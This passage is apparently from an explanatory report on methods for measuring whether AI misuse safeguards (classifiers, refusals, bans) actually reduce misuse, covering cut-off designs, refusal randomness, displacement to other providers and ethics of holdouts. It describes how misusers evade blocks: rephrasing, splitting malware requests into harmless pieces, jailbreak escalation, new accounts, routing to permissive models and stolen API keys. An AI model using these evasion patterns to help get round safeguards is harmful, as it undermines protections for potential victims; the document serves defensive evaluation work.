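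The classifier has two cut-offs. Facebook hides a comment that passes the lower one, so readers see it only if they change a setting to show all comments. It deletes a comment that passes the higher one and warns the author. Authors with another recent violation also can't post for a day.

For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a cut-off. They then counted the user's later posts and comments, and how many of the later comments Facebook hid or deleted, which was their measure of rule-breaking. They did the same for each thread of comments under a post. The main estimates for deletion are:

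| Who they followed | Outcome | Average just below the cut-off | Effect of deletion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders, 7 days | Rule-breaking | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| First-time offenders, 7 days | All comments | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |
| First-time offenders, 28 days | Rule-breaking | | −0.19 | −0.29 to −0.09 |
| First-time offenders, 28 days | All comments | | −2.0 | −10.1 to +6.1 |
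| Repeat offenders, 28 days | Rule-breaking | | −0.28 | −0.48 to −0.07 |
| Threads with up to 20 comments | Rule-breaking | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| The same, leaving out the author | Rule-breaking | | −0.88 | −1.53 to −0.22 |
| Threads with more than 20 comments | Rule-breaking | | +2.3 | −3.0 to +7.6 |

Deletion roughly halved first-time offenders' rule-breaking over the following week, partly because they commented less. Their total comments fell by about a third, so rule-breaking per comment fell by only about a quarter.

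The evidence is thin for Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' conclusion that the effect on rule-breaking lasted while users gradually went back to commenting as much as before. The 28-day interval for comments is so wide that it easily includes the first week's estimate of −4.6. The effect on rule-breaking may also have faded, because the counts are cumulative and the extra three weeks add only about 0.08 to the first week's reduction of 0.12. That comparison is rough, since the 28-day sample has 60,175 users and the 7-day sample has 162,149.

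In short threads, most of the reduction came from people other than the author, which suggests that removing one threatening comment stopped others from replying in kind. A study of moderated users alone would miss this benefit. This benefit probably matters less for chatbots, where most conversations are private.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect. Over a week, first-time offenders' rule-breaking changed by +0.007, with an interval from −0.011 to +0.026. Comments just below the higher cut-off were usually hidden already, so the deletion estimates measure the effect of deletion plus a warning relative to hiding the comment, not relative to leaving it alone.

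The checks support the design. If users could tell how their comments would score, they might reword them to land just below a cut-off, and comments would pile up there. The researchers found no pile-up, and no significant jumps in a placebo test on the period before each comment. The main weakness is that the outcome counts only the rule-breaking that Facebook caught, so a user who learned to phrase threats more carefully would appear to have stopped breaking the rules.

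### What changes with an AI misuse classifier

The estimate holds only near the cut-off, and the most serious requests score far above it. An outright request for help with a nerve agent will get a very high score. The provider blocks almost every request at that level, so there are almost no similar unblocked requests to compare with them.

The position of the cut-off also determines which users the estimate applies to. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology boundary that included a "safety margin" of requests it considered very likely benign. A regression discontinuity at that boundary would mostly have measured how a fallback affects people with harmless questions. This would be useful evidence about lost legitimate use, but would provide little evidence about misuse.

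When Anthropic retrained the classifier in August, the boundary moved closer to dual-use research, so the same study run a month later would have covered different people. Boundaries also move the other way. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. Retraining also changes the scores, so an analyst cannot pool requests that scored 0.79 under the old version with requests that scored 0.79 under the new one.

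A provider that keeps the same classifier and moves only the cut-off can also use a difference-in-differences design. If it lowers the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.70, it starts blocking requests that score between the two. It still answers requests that score just below 0.70, and these can serve as the control group.

The way providers choose cut-offs suits the design fairly well. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set one so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Requests just above a cut-off chosen this way are unlikely to differ sharply from those just below it.

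In one version of their two-stage system, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second, which decided what to refuse. Crossing the first cut-off therefore raises the chance of a block very little. If that chance rises by 1 percentage point and a block reduces repeat misuse by 10 points, repeat misuse will fall by only 0.1 points at the first cut-off. That would be hard to distinguish from noise, so the analyst should use the second cut-off.

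These classifiers also rescore a response while the model is writing it. If the system stops a response as soon as its score passes 0.80, it may record a score of 0.81 for a response that would have reached 0.99. Clearly dangerous responses would then appear just above the cut-off, next to borderline responses that peaked at 0.79. Analysts can avoid this problem by using the score the request receives before the model starts to answer.

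Chatbot users can learn where the cut-off is more easily than Facebook commenters can. They see a block immediately and can try again, and Anthropic advises them on its help page that editing a message before retrying often helps. Requests just below the cut-off will therefore include many successful second and third attempts by persistent people. If those people later send more harmful requests than others do, blocking will look more effective than it is. The analyst can reduce this bias by using only each account's first request near the cut-off, and only if the classifier had not blocked an earlier request from that account.

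The design also needs a lot of data. An A/B test needs about 850 users per arm to detect a fall from 30% to 24%. With evenly spread scores and equal weights, a regression discontinuity needs about four times as many, or 3,400 on each side, because it compares two fitted lines at the cut-off, where both lines end and are least certain. If the classifier flags 0.05% of requests and a tenth of those score close enough to the cut-off, the provider needs about 68 million requests. Keeping only one request per account raises the number further.

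### When a model refuses only some of the time

*RAW*, by Pavel Kireyev of the London School of Economics, uses the randomness in a model's replies instead of a cut-off. A language model usually draws each word at random from a set of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. In Kireyev's largest set of logs, one request for a cartoon plot about hypnosis appears word for word in ten conversations. The model refused it nine times and answered it once. If chance alone decided which users were refused, differences in what users did next show the effect of the refusal. An A/B test of refusals would require the provider to answer some risky prompts deliberately, whereas this method uses answers the model has already given.

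Kireyev takes the first exchange in each conversation and keeps those whose prompts an OpenAI moderation tool scores as at least slightly risky. A language model labels each reply as a refusal or not. The outcome is whether the user sends another message in the same conversation.

To hold the content of the prompt fixed, Kireyev next converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together, and adds the risk score. Kireyev gets one estimate by pairing refused prompts with near-duplicates that the model answered.

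Matching discards most of the data, so the main estimate uses a "doubly robust" method that includes every conversation in the risky set. One statistical model predicts how likely users are to continue if they get an answer. Another predicts e, the chance that the chatbot refuses the prompt. The effect on refused users is then:

effect = share who continued after a refusal − share predicted to continue had they got an answer − average prediction error on answered prompts

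The doubly robust estimator predicts what refused users would have done after an answer, then corrects that prediction using the model's errors (actual minus predicted outcomes) on answered prompts. Each answered prompt gets a weight of e / (1 − e), where e is its estimated probability of refusal, so prompts that closely resemble refused ones count most. For example, suppose 20% of refused users continue and the model predicts that 30% would have continued after an answer. If 34% of similar users who got an answer continued, the prediction was 4 points too low, and the estimated effect of refusal is 20 − (30 + 4) = −14 points. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average in large samples if either the outcome model or the refusal model is right. Neither model can correct for a trait that is missing from the data.

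Kireyev applied the method to 15 chatbot models, four of them on two sets of logs, which gave 19 estimates. The logs come from WildChat and from a public demo site where people tried out different models. Thirteen estimates were precise enough for the main analysis, and in seven of those, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who continued. The table lists these seven and two of the six without a significant effect. The "risky sample" rows use logs that contain only risky prompts.

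| Model and logs | Effect of a refusal on continuing (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version, risky sample | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, risky sample | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b, demo site | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024, risky sample | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b, demo site | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
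| GPT-4o, risky sample | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, risky sample | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky sample | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Adjusting for the prompt changed the estimates a lot for some models. For Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjusted estimate was −3 points and not significant. People who send risky prompts to that model tend to leave early whether or not it refuses.

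The effect also depends on who is using the model. The estimate for the same version of GPT-4o was −7.6 on general traffic and −2.9 on the risky sample, so a provider cannot apply a figure from another company's logs to its own users. The estimates for GPT-4 shrink from one version to the next, but their intervals overlap too much to establish a trend.

These logs run from April 2023 to July 2025, and the models in them are long out of date. Many of the users were enthusiasts and testers. The most important limitation is that the outcome measures whether people leave, not whether a refusal prevented harm, so a would-be fraudster who gives up counts the same as a nurse who goes elsewhere.

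### Is the refusal really random?

The central assumption is that, among prompts with the same content and risk score, nothing that affects the user's next step also affects the chance of a refusal. But even closely matched prompts can differ in content. In one of Kireyev's matched pairs, one prompt asks for something bad to say when cursing at neighbours, and the other asks for something harmful to say when destroying someone's house. Restricting the pairs to almost identical wording is therefore an important check. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, this changed the matched estimate only from −11.9 to −11.7. For the January 2024 version, the estimate moved from −3.8 to −3.3, and its interval then included zero.

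Kireyev also calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn each matched result. The measure, Γ, is the factor by which the confounder could multiply the odds of a refusal for one member of a pair relative to the other. At a Γ of 1, chance alone determines which of the two the model refuses. Six of the 13 main results would still hold at a Γ of 3. This is reassuring if any hidden differences are small, but the calculation doesn't measure their size.

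The assumption is fairly plausible for the WildChat logs, where nearly every conversation in a set used one version of the model at one temperature. On the demo site, users could adjust the temperature, and the logs do not record what they chose.

The assumption that a prompt's embedding and risk score capture all confounders is much less plausible for a product such as Claude in 2026. Anthropic's safety checks read a user's memory, files, search results and connected services as well as the latest message. Because of this and account trust signals, a user's history is a confounder that neither the embedding nor the risk score captures.

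Even where the assumption holds, most harmful prompts have no chance variation to use. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four small open models, 20 times each at various temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got replies that varied between refusal, partial help and compliance. The rest got the same kind of reply every time. In one model, 89% of prompts about copyrighted text were highly unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Some of the apparent changes were labelling errors.

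The method therefore shares the main limit of the cut-off design, which is that it measures effects only on borderline requests. The strictest safeguards are also the hardest to study. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, many so predictably that Kireyev had to leave the model out of the main results.

### Replaying a request to find the odds

RAW has to estimate the chance of a refusal from other people's prompts, but a provider can measure it directly by sending the same request to the same model repeatedly and counting refusals. Athey, Imbens and Ji developed this approach in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) for features of a chatbot's replies, such as tone, and a refusal is one such feature. They call each exchange a "micro experiment" because the user got one reply but could have got another.

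Knowing the chance of a refusal removes the selection problem. Suppose the logs contain 200 conversations from two contexts:

| | Chance of a refusal | Users who later send a harmful request, if refused | The same, if answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A, 100 conversations | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Context B, 100 conversations | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Refusals reduce later misuse by 10 percentage points in both contexts, but 80 of the 100 refusals happen in context A, where users are more persistent. As a result, the raw share of conversations with later misuse is 34% after a refusal and 26% after an answer, which makes refusals appear to increase misuse. To correct this, the analyst weights each conversation by the inverse of the probability of the reply it got. A refused conversation counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 in context A and 1/0.2 = 5 in context B, so the two contexts contribute equally. The weighted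 shares are 25% after a refusal and 35% after an answer, which recovers the 10-point reduction.

With only a few replays, the estimated chance of each result is rough, and dividing by it makes the weights too large on average. Athey and colleagues solve this by replaying each request until the original result has occurred a set number of times, then dividing the number of replays by that set number, which gives weights that are right on average. For example, if the model refused in the live conversation and it takes eight replays to get five more refusals, the weight is 8/5 = 1.6.

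A replay accounts for hidden traits only if it reproduces everything that influenced the original reply, including the model version, temperature, saved memory and any account signals. Athey and colleagues propose testing this by checking, for example, that among requests the model refuses in 60% of replays, it also refused about 60% in live use. This test matters because differences in set-up caused most of the largest errors when OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations.

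To avoid extreme weights, Athey and colleagues also recommend dropping requests whose result is nearly certain, which again excludes the most dangerous ones. The estimate applies only to refusals as the model words them. In RAW's data for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced continued use by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, although the intervals overlap.

### Do blocked users retry, rephrase or stop?

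Kireyev used a language model to sort what people wrote after a refusal. Of the messages that contained any text, 58% retried or rephrased the request and 20% escalated with jailbreak-style tactics, so people who continued the conversation were mostly pushing for the same thing. About 10% of the messages changed the subject and 8% complained.

However, only about 14% of the refused conversations in the main analysis continued at all, and users who left may not have given up, since they could paste the same prompt into a new conversation. In the three largest sets of WildChat logs, 77–84% of the matched pairs came from the same internet address, so this probably happened often. It could even produce a negative estimate when nobody gives up. If a user leaves a refused conversation, gets an answer in a new one and carries on there, the data will contain a refusal followed by departure and an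 answer followed by continued use.

A provider can avoid this problem by following each account across all conversations and models for perhaps 30 days, instead of following single conversations. Using the cut-off, it would start with each account's first request that scored near 0.80, then divide the jump in later behaviour at the cut-off by the jump in the chance of a block. Using replays, it would start with requests that the model sometimes refuses and weight them by the measured chances of refusal.

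The share of users who retry is a poor outcome to compare because people who got an answer have no need to retry, though many still refine their requests. In RAW's data, 83% of the messages that followed an answer repeated or refined the original request. It is more useful to compare the share of users who had obtained the harmful answer by the end of the 30 days. If everyone the classifier lets through gets it at once, and 35 of every 100 blocked users get it later by rewording, the block prevented the other 65 from getting it. The comparison also shows whether blocked users send fewer new harmful requests over the month.

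The provider should count those new requests per account, rather than as a share of later messages, because a refusal changes what people ask next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which one model is at least as good as another on both easy and difficult writing tasks. Its overall success rate is still lower, about 81% against 87%, because its better answers encourage people to bring it harder tasks. A block that drives legitimate users away could likewise raise the harmful share of messages.

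How the safeguard works also affects the count of new attempts. After a fallback, a Claude conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back, and the original request can then trigger the classifier again. Later flags in the same conversation may therefore not be new attempts, so the provider should count new attempts only in new conversations. Anthropic also charges for some refusals, including those by its biology classifiers, to disrupt coordinated attacks. In cybersecurity, a block before any output is free, so price could partly explain a lower retry rate in biology.

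When people review accounts before banning them, differences in review time offer another source of chance variation. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) used the varying delays before human moderators removed comments on ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, and found that removal reduced later rule-breaking. A provider could similarly compare flagged accounts that reviewers reached quickly with similar accounts still in the queue, counting harmful requests over the same days. This would work only if the queue order were close to random, because reviewers who start with the worst accounts would recreate the selection problem.

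## Users who adapt or move elsewhere

People who misuse AI models have a reason to defeat a safeguard, whereas patients in a drug trial rarely try to stop the drug from working. They also learn something about the safeguard each time it blocks them. Their reactions change how much misuse happens and which records it leaves. Users can also move their misuse into the control group, which biases the estimate in a way that collecting more data doesn't fix.

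### Four responses to a block

When a provider blocks a request, the user can give up, rephrase it, open another account, or switch to a different model. That model may belong to another company or be open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on hardware they control.

| Response | What the provider's logs show | What else could leave the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up | Harmful requests stop | Moving to another provider |
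| Rephrases | Similar requests after the block, then no flags if a wording works | Losing interest |
| Opens another account | One account goes quiet and a new one appears | One misuser leaving and another arriving |
| Switches model | Harmful requests stop | Giving up |

A user who gives up after a refusal looks the same in the provider's logs as one who switches to another tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused and the user stopped asking. Until the end of the month, anyone reading the logs would have had reason to think the refusal had worked. Then the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI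 found matching posts online with almost no engagement, but nobody knows whether the campaign would have done better with ChatGPT's help.

Rephrasing can make misuse look like ordinary work. Nimmo and colleagues describe a Russian-speaking malware developer who, after ChatGPT refused direct requests, asked for pieces of code that were harmless on their own. A classifier that evaluates each request separately would record less misuse, even though the developer was still working on the same project.

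A banned user who opens a new account looks like a new user, so the ban appears to have worked. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions covert access to Claude, including for work on making a virus more transmissible, but the operator returned within days.

The operator also changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Before release, the developers ran a test that failed if a prompt Claude would normally reject still reached Claude. Anthropic's count of refusals from such a platform would fall towards zero because the requests would no longer reach Claude.

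Providers can sometimes see where users went. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills by training its own model on Fable's answers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded its results. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. An analyst looking only at Fable would have seen the misuse stop and missed the move to other models.

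Misuse that moves to a weaker model may do less harm. A researcher working on bird flu adaptation in mammals used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that the models gave limited help, mostly clerical. Counting this as one case before the safeguard and one after would miss the safeguard's benefit.

Other actors combine models from the start. A network of fake dating apps used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for images and short suggested replies. Nimmo and colleagues describe a Russian influence operation, "Stop News", that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. Blocking one model could stop such an operation or shift one of its tasks to another model.

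Actors also change their habits after being exposed. After an earlier disruption, the Stop News operation returned with far fewer AI-generated images. Scam networks restarted with altered behaviour, and one asked ChatGPT to remove the em dashes that many readers associate with AI writing. A measurement classifier trained on an operation's old habits could miss the operation when it returns.

These reports are good evidence that each response happens, but not of how common it is, because companies have more chances to detect persistent actors. Somebody who quits after one refusal is unlikely to appear in a case study. Not everyone switches to an unmonitored alternative when one is available. OpenAI had found that the Chinese "cyber special operations" emphasised locally run Chinese models, but OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two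 other operations from China that used ChatGPT, for reasons OpenAI could not determine.

### What displacement does to the estimate

Suppose a new classifier stops 10 cases of misuse per 100,000 conversations at provider A. Provider B is equally large, changes nothing and serves as the control. A share d of the 10 cases moves to B, and nothing else changes at either company. Misuse then changes by −10 at A and by +10d at B, so:

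difference-in-differences = −10 − 10d = −10(1 + d)

total change across both = −10 + 10d = −10(1 − d)

| Share that moves, d | Change at A | Change at B | Difference-in-differences | Total across both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.4 | −10 | +4 | −14 | −6 |
| 1 | −10 | +10 | −20 | 0 |

When d is 0.4, the estimate is −14, but the real reduction is 6. The estimate adds the 4 displaced cases to the 10 when it should subtract them. If every case moves, the estimated reduction is largest even though the safeguard prevents nothing.

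Using a larger control provider solves only part of the problem. If B has ten times as many conversations as A, the 4 displaced cases raise B's rate by only 0.4, and the estimate is −10.4. That is close to the correct effect on A, which may be all that A's managers want to know, but far from the reduction of 6 across both companies.

Measuring at both companies also misses cases that move to open-weight models. Suppose that 1 of the 4 displaced cases goes to B and 3 go to models that people run themselves. Adding the changes at A and B gives −10 + 1 = −9, although the real reduction is still 6. Similarly, a provider that measures only one of its own products can miss cases that move to another. Grok's website and app, for example, kept producing images that its account on X refused.

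Difference-in-differences can also underestimate the reduction when actors combine models. If B's misusers depend on A's model for planning, stopping 10 cases at A might also prevent 2 at B. Then d is −0.2, and difference-in-differences gives −8, although the real reduction is 12.

### One actor in both arms

Displacement can also happen inside an A/B test. If the provider randomises accounts independently, a person with two accounts has a 50% chance of having one in each arm. With five accounts, the chance of having at least one in each arm is 94%. Google reports that threat actors use automated registration to cycle through accounts, so the most active misusers may well be in both arms.

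Suppose each arm would have 20 cases per 100,000 accounts without the new classifier. The classifier stops 10 in the treated arm, but people repeat 4 of them from accounts they hold in the control arm. The treated arm now has 10 cases and the control arm has 24, so the estimated effect is −14. After a full launch, those people would have no unprotected account to use, and both arms would fall to 10. The true effect of launching at this provider is therefore −10, which the test overstates by 40%.

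Bans can cause the opposite error, making the new classifier look less effective than it is. If it flags one account and investigators then ban all of its owner's accounts, including some in the control arm, misuse falls in that arm too. If misuse falls by 10 cases in the treatment arm and by 5 in the control arm, and no misuse moves to the control arm, the estimated effect is −10 − (−5) = −5.

The remedy is to randomise linked accounts as a group. Before the test, the provider groups accounts that seem to belong to the same person or organisation, for example because they share payment details. A new account that matches an existing group joins that group's arm. If this prevents three of the four cases from crossing over, the test's estimate is −11 instead of −14.

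Linking accounts reduces the number of independent units, sometimes drastically. A campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak to copy Claude's abilities. If linked, these accounts would all be assigned to the same arm and could dominate its results. Linking also takes investigative work, and it fails most often with skilled actors who keep their accounts separate. The misuse that still moves between arms will therefore come disproportionately from the people the provider most wants to stop.

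An account does not always correspond to one person or organisation. One Claude account that Anthropic investigated was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. Such misuse appears under the names of legitimate customers, who may be in different arms of a study, so grouping accounts by owner would not keep the hacktivist in one arm.

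### Switching the whole service on and off

A provider can switch a safeguard on and off for everyone, so that a person with ten accounts faces the same rules on all of them at any given time. The provider divides the study into periods, randomly chooses when the safeguard runs, and compares misuse between "on" and "off" periods.

The sample size is now the number of periods, regardless of how many users there are. Suppose the provider randomises 24 weeks, half on and half off, with a million conversations a week. Sampling noise gives the weekly misuse rate a standard deviation of about 1.4 per 100,000, and events such as a new jailbreak add separate variation with a standard deviation of 3 per 100,000. The difference between the 12 "on" weeks and the 12 "off" weeks has a standard error of about 1.35. The study would easily detect a fall of 10 per 100,000, but it would have less than 80%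 power to detect a fall smaller than about 3.8.

People can also wait for an "off" week. If the safeguard stops 10 cases in an "on" week and 4 of them happen in the next "off" week instead, the comparison again gives −14 when the real effect is −6. A secret, random schedule makes waiting harder. But workarounds that people learn during "on" weeks still work later, which can make the safeguard look weaker than it would at first launch.

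Longer periods reduce both kinds of carry-over, especially if the analyst leaves out the first days of each one, but they also mean fewer periods and a noisier estimate. The provider removes a protection from everyone during the "off" periods, which makes this design hard to justify for dangerous capabilities. The design also doesn't account for people who leave for another company.

### Looking beyond one provider

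To estimate displacement, analysts need to measure misuse wherever users might go. The deepfake-forum study looked for increases on other sites after a law and a shutdown. AI companies could score samples of their traffic with the same classifier and human reviewers, then add up the changes in misuse across companies. They would also need a control that displaced users are unlikely to reach, such as an unrelated kind of misuse. A provider that receives those users can't be used to estimate what would have happened without the safeguard, because the safeguard has changed its traffic too.

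Companies can sometimes recognise the same actor across different companies' models. Using details Anthropic published, Nimmo and colleagues linked an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI typically saw such actors plan their schemes with ChatGPT and then carry them out with other models. But a match made months later does not show whether a particular ban caused the move. To find out, a study would need to follow a defined set of actors from before the safeguard began.

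Security researchers can see activity across providers, which no single AI company can do. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Cisco's Talos team collected from threat actors' machines, which ran tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Such logs could show whether a request that one model refused reappeared in another tool minutes later. But they cover only the machines whose logs researchers obtained, and careful actors are probably under-represented.

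Posts on criminal forums are a cruder measure. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that the security company Bitsight tracked posts on 16 forums from February to August 2026. Discussion of jailbreaking grew by roughly three quarters, and mentions of open-weight models rose sharply. This is consistent with users moving away from monitored services, but people may discuss models they don't use, and safeguards are not the only possible cause. Price alone could attract people, since one reseller offered an open-weight model for about 5 cents per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official service.

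Bitsight also tracked ordinary crime vocabulary, which works like a placebo outcome. Mentions of phishing fell by 8.5% and mentions of ransomware by 49%, while AI discussion grew by 45%. The growth in AI discussion was therefore not simply a result of busier forums. But takedowns and moves to private channels probably explain part of the fall in ransomware talk, so the difference between the ransomware and AI trends is partly due to who left the forums.

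### Why effects fade

A safeguard's effect may fade over several months as people find workarounds, which is one reason to keep a holdout. The decline can be sudden when people share workarounds, because one person may search for weeks for a wording that works, but everyone who reads it can use it that day. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to see which would extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the lab then built a larger operation on the techniques that had worked, so the trial's high rejection rate would have been a poor predictor of what happened next.

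Effects can also grow, for example when a provider fixes the weaknesses that people exploit or keeps finding their replacement accounts. Longer follow-up would reveal either pattern, but it also gives people more time to change accounts and move between arms. The provider will probably want to update the safeguard before the study ends, and the estimate will then cover a series of versions instead of one classifier.

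### People who never try

Deterrence affects people who would have misused a model but never try because they expect to fail or get caught. They trigger no flag and may never open an account, so analysts can only infer deterrence from a fall in the number of attempts.

An ordinary A/B test misses deterrence that comes from publicity, because people in both arms read the same announcement. Suppose the announcement of a new classifier reduces misuse from 20 to 15 cases per 100,000 accounts in both arms, and blocking reduces it further to 8 in the treated arm. The test would show a reduction of 7 cases per 100,000, although the announcement and the classifier together reduced misuse by 12.

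To measure the effect of an announcement, a provider would have to vary who hears it or when. It could notify users in randomly chosen regions first, though news would soon spread to the others. It could also randomise the announcement dates of many safeguards and compare attempts before and after each announcement. Both designs require the provider to count attempts per potential user, because people who are put off from joining would otherwise be left out. Even then, a fall in attempts could mean that people had gone straight to an open-weight model.

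### From effort to misuse deterred

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked with the UK AI Security Institute on *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which sets out the mathematics of an uplift model for developers who have no field data. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs concerns a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm.

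Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps toward that harm. Hired testers then try to get useful answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how long they take to fulfil one request, two requests, and so on. During this test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores instead of banning them. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks to measure how much time to add for each ban.

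The model converts this effort into risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from each success, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries.

Safeguards enter the model by making the same progress take longer:

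p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

A person who makes Q useful requests a day needs r/Q days to make r of them. Evading safeguards adds E(r) days, so the person takes longer to reach the same chance of success.

For example, suppose 100 people make an attempt each year, and each has a 20% chance of success if they persist long enough and none otherwise. With an unprotected assistant, an attempt must last 10 weeks, and 40 people persist that long, so 8 succeed. Safeguards raise the requirement to 25 weeks, which only 10 people reach, so 2 succeed. Without any assistant, the work takes 40 weeks, and 5 people persist, so 1 succeeds. The assistant's "uplift", the number of successes it adds, is 7 without safeguards and 1 with them.

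Users who adapt could violate some of the model's assumptions. It fixes the number of attempts per year, so safeguards cannot deter anyone from trying and a well-known jailbreak cannot attract new people. It also assumes that safeguards don't change which requests people make or the order they make them in, but the biology platform's operator sent the difficult requests to other companies. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can make all of them conservative. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

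They also simulate what happens when a jailbreak that works on any request suddenly appears. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month has enough time. But they assume the jailbreak does not change how often people try.

Usage records contain too few attempts at mass harm to estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed or how much damage a success would cause, so those inputs must come from experts and controlled tests. Records of more common misuse, such as fraud, could help estimate the behavioural inputs, though people planning mass harm may behave differently.

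The most useful input would be f(t), the time people are willing to spend. A provider could follow linked accounts from their first harmful request to their last, but people who moved elsewhere would look like people who gave up. Suppose 100 people are blocked and 60 disappear within a week, 30 of them to another provider. From its logs, the provider would estimate that 40% persisted for more than a week, but up to 70% may have. Using the lower figure would not be conservative, because it would make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

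An A/B test with linked accounts could check E(r), the time lost to evasion, by comparing how long people in each arm take to obtain a harmful answer. The analysis should count people who never succeed as still trying when the study ends, because dropping them would leave only the fastest. If real misusers were quicker than the hired testers, the safety case would underestimate the risk.

Providers could also measure how long banned people take to return, though they will miss any returns they fail to recognise. The biology platform's operator took only days, but a novice working alone might take longer or not return at all. Randomised announcements could show how safeguards affect the number of attempts, which would let developers estimate a instead of assuming a fixed value.

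## Ethical, legal and practical limits

Many of the designs that give the clearest answers leave some people without a safeguard that the provider expects to work. If a provider withholds a new fraud classifier from a random 5% of accounts, it will probably let through some frauds that the classifier would have stopped. The people who lose money may never have used the product, whereas the risks of a drug trial fall mostly on patients who agreed to take part.

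This objection assumes that the safeguard works. *Does equipoise exist for masking children for COVID-19?* notes that randomised trials have found many treatments that clinicians strongly believed in to be ineffective. A safeguard can likewise fail or make things worse.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections for under-18s, in August 2026. The non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT before and after the launch, using 201 prompts that three child psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the share of replies giving a hotline number fell from 33% to 23%, and the share mentioning a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. Some other replies improved. The test measured replies to researchers rather than outcomes for teenagers, and OpenAI had revised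 its rules for under-18s at the same time. Still, it shows that replies can omit basic help, such as a hotline number, more often after a package of protections is launched.

Launching a safeguard without a test exposes every user to any harm it causes. Suppose a new safeguard harms 1 in 10,000 of a product's 100 million users. Launching it for everyone harms 10,000 people, while testing it on 5% of users harms 500 and makes the problem easier to find. If the safeguard helps 1 in 10,000, the same test delays help for 9,500 people. Whether the test is justified therefore depends on how uncertain the provider is about the safeguard's effect.

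### Equipoise

Equipoise is medical ethicists' term for real uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. As *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* explains, Charles Fried's original version required the individual investigator to have no preference. Benjamin Freedman's later version requires only that the expert community be uncertain, so a doctor with a hunch can still run a trial. The term is still ambiguous, so for *What do we talk about when we talk about "equipoise"?*, Dewar, Chevrier and colleagues (2023) interviewed 45 researchers, ethics board chairs and philosophers about how they use it.

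Freedman's version is harder to apply to AI safeguards because the provider that wants to run the test holds much of the evidence. It could claim to be uncertain whenever that was convenient. Outside specialists who had seen the evidence, such as suicide-prevention clinicians or fraud investigators, would be better judges of whether the uncertainty was real.

The uncertainty should concern the safeguard's overall effect. Experts may be sure that a stricter classifier blocks more scams but unsure whether that justifies blocking more legitimate business emails. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* also cites a requirement that a trial be able to help resolve the uncertainty. A test with too few users to detect a plausible effect fails this requirement and exposes people to risk while the provider learns almost nothing.

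### Why people object to experiments

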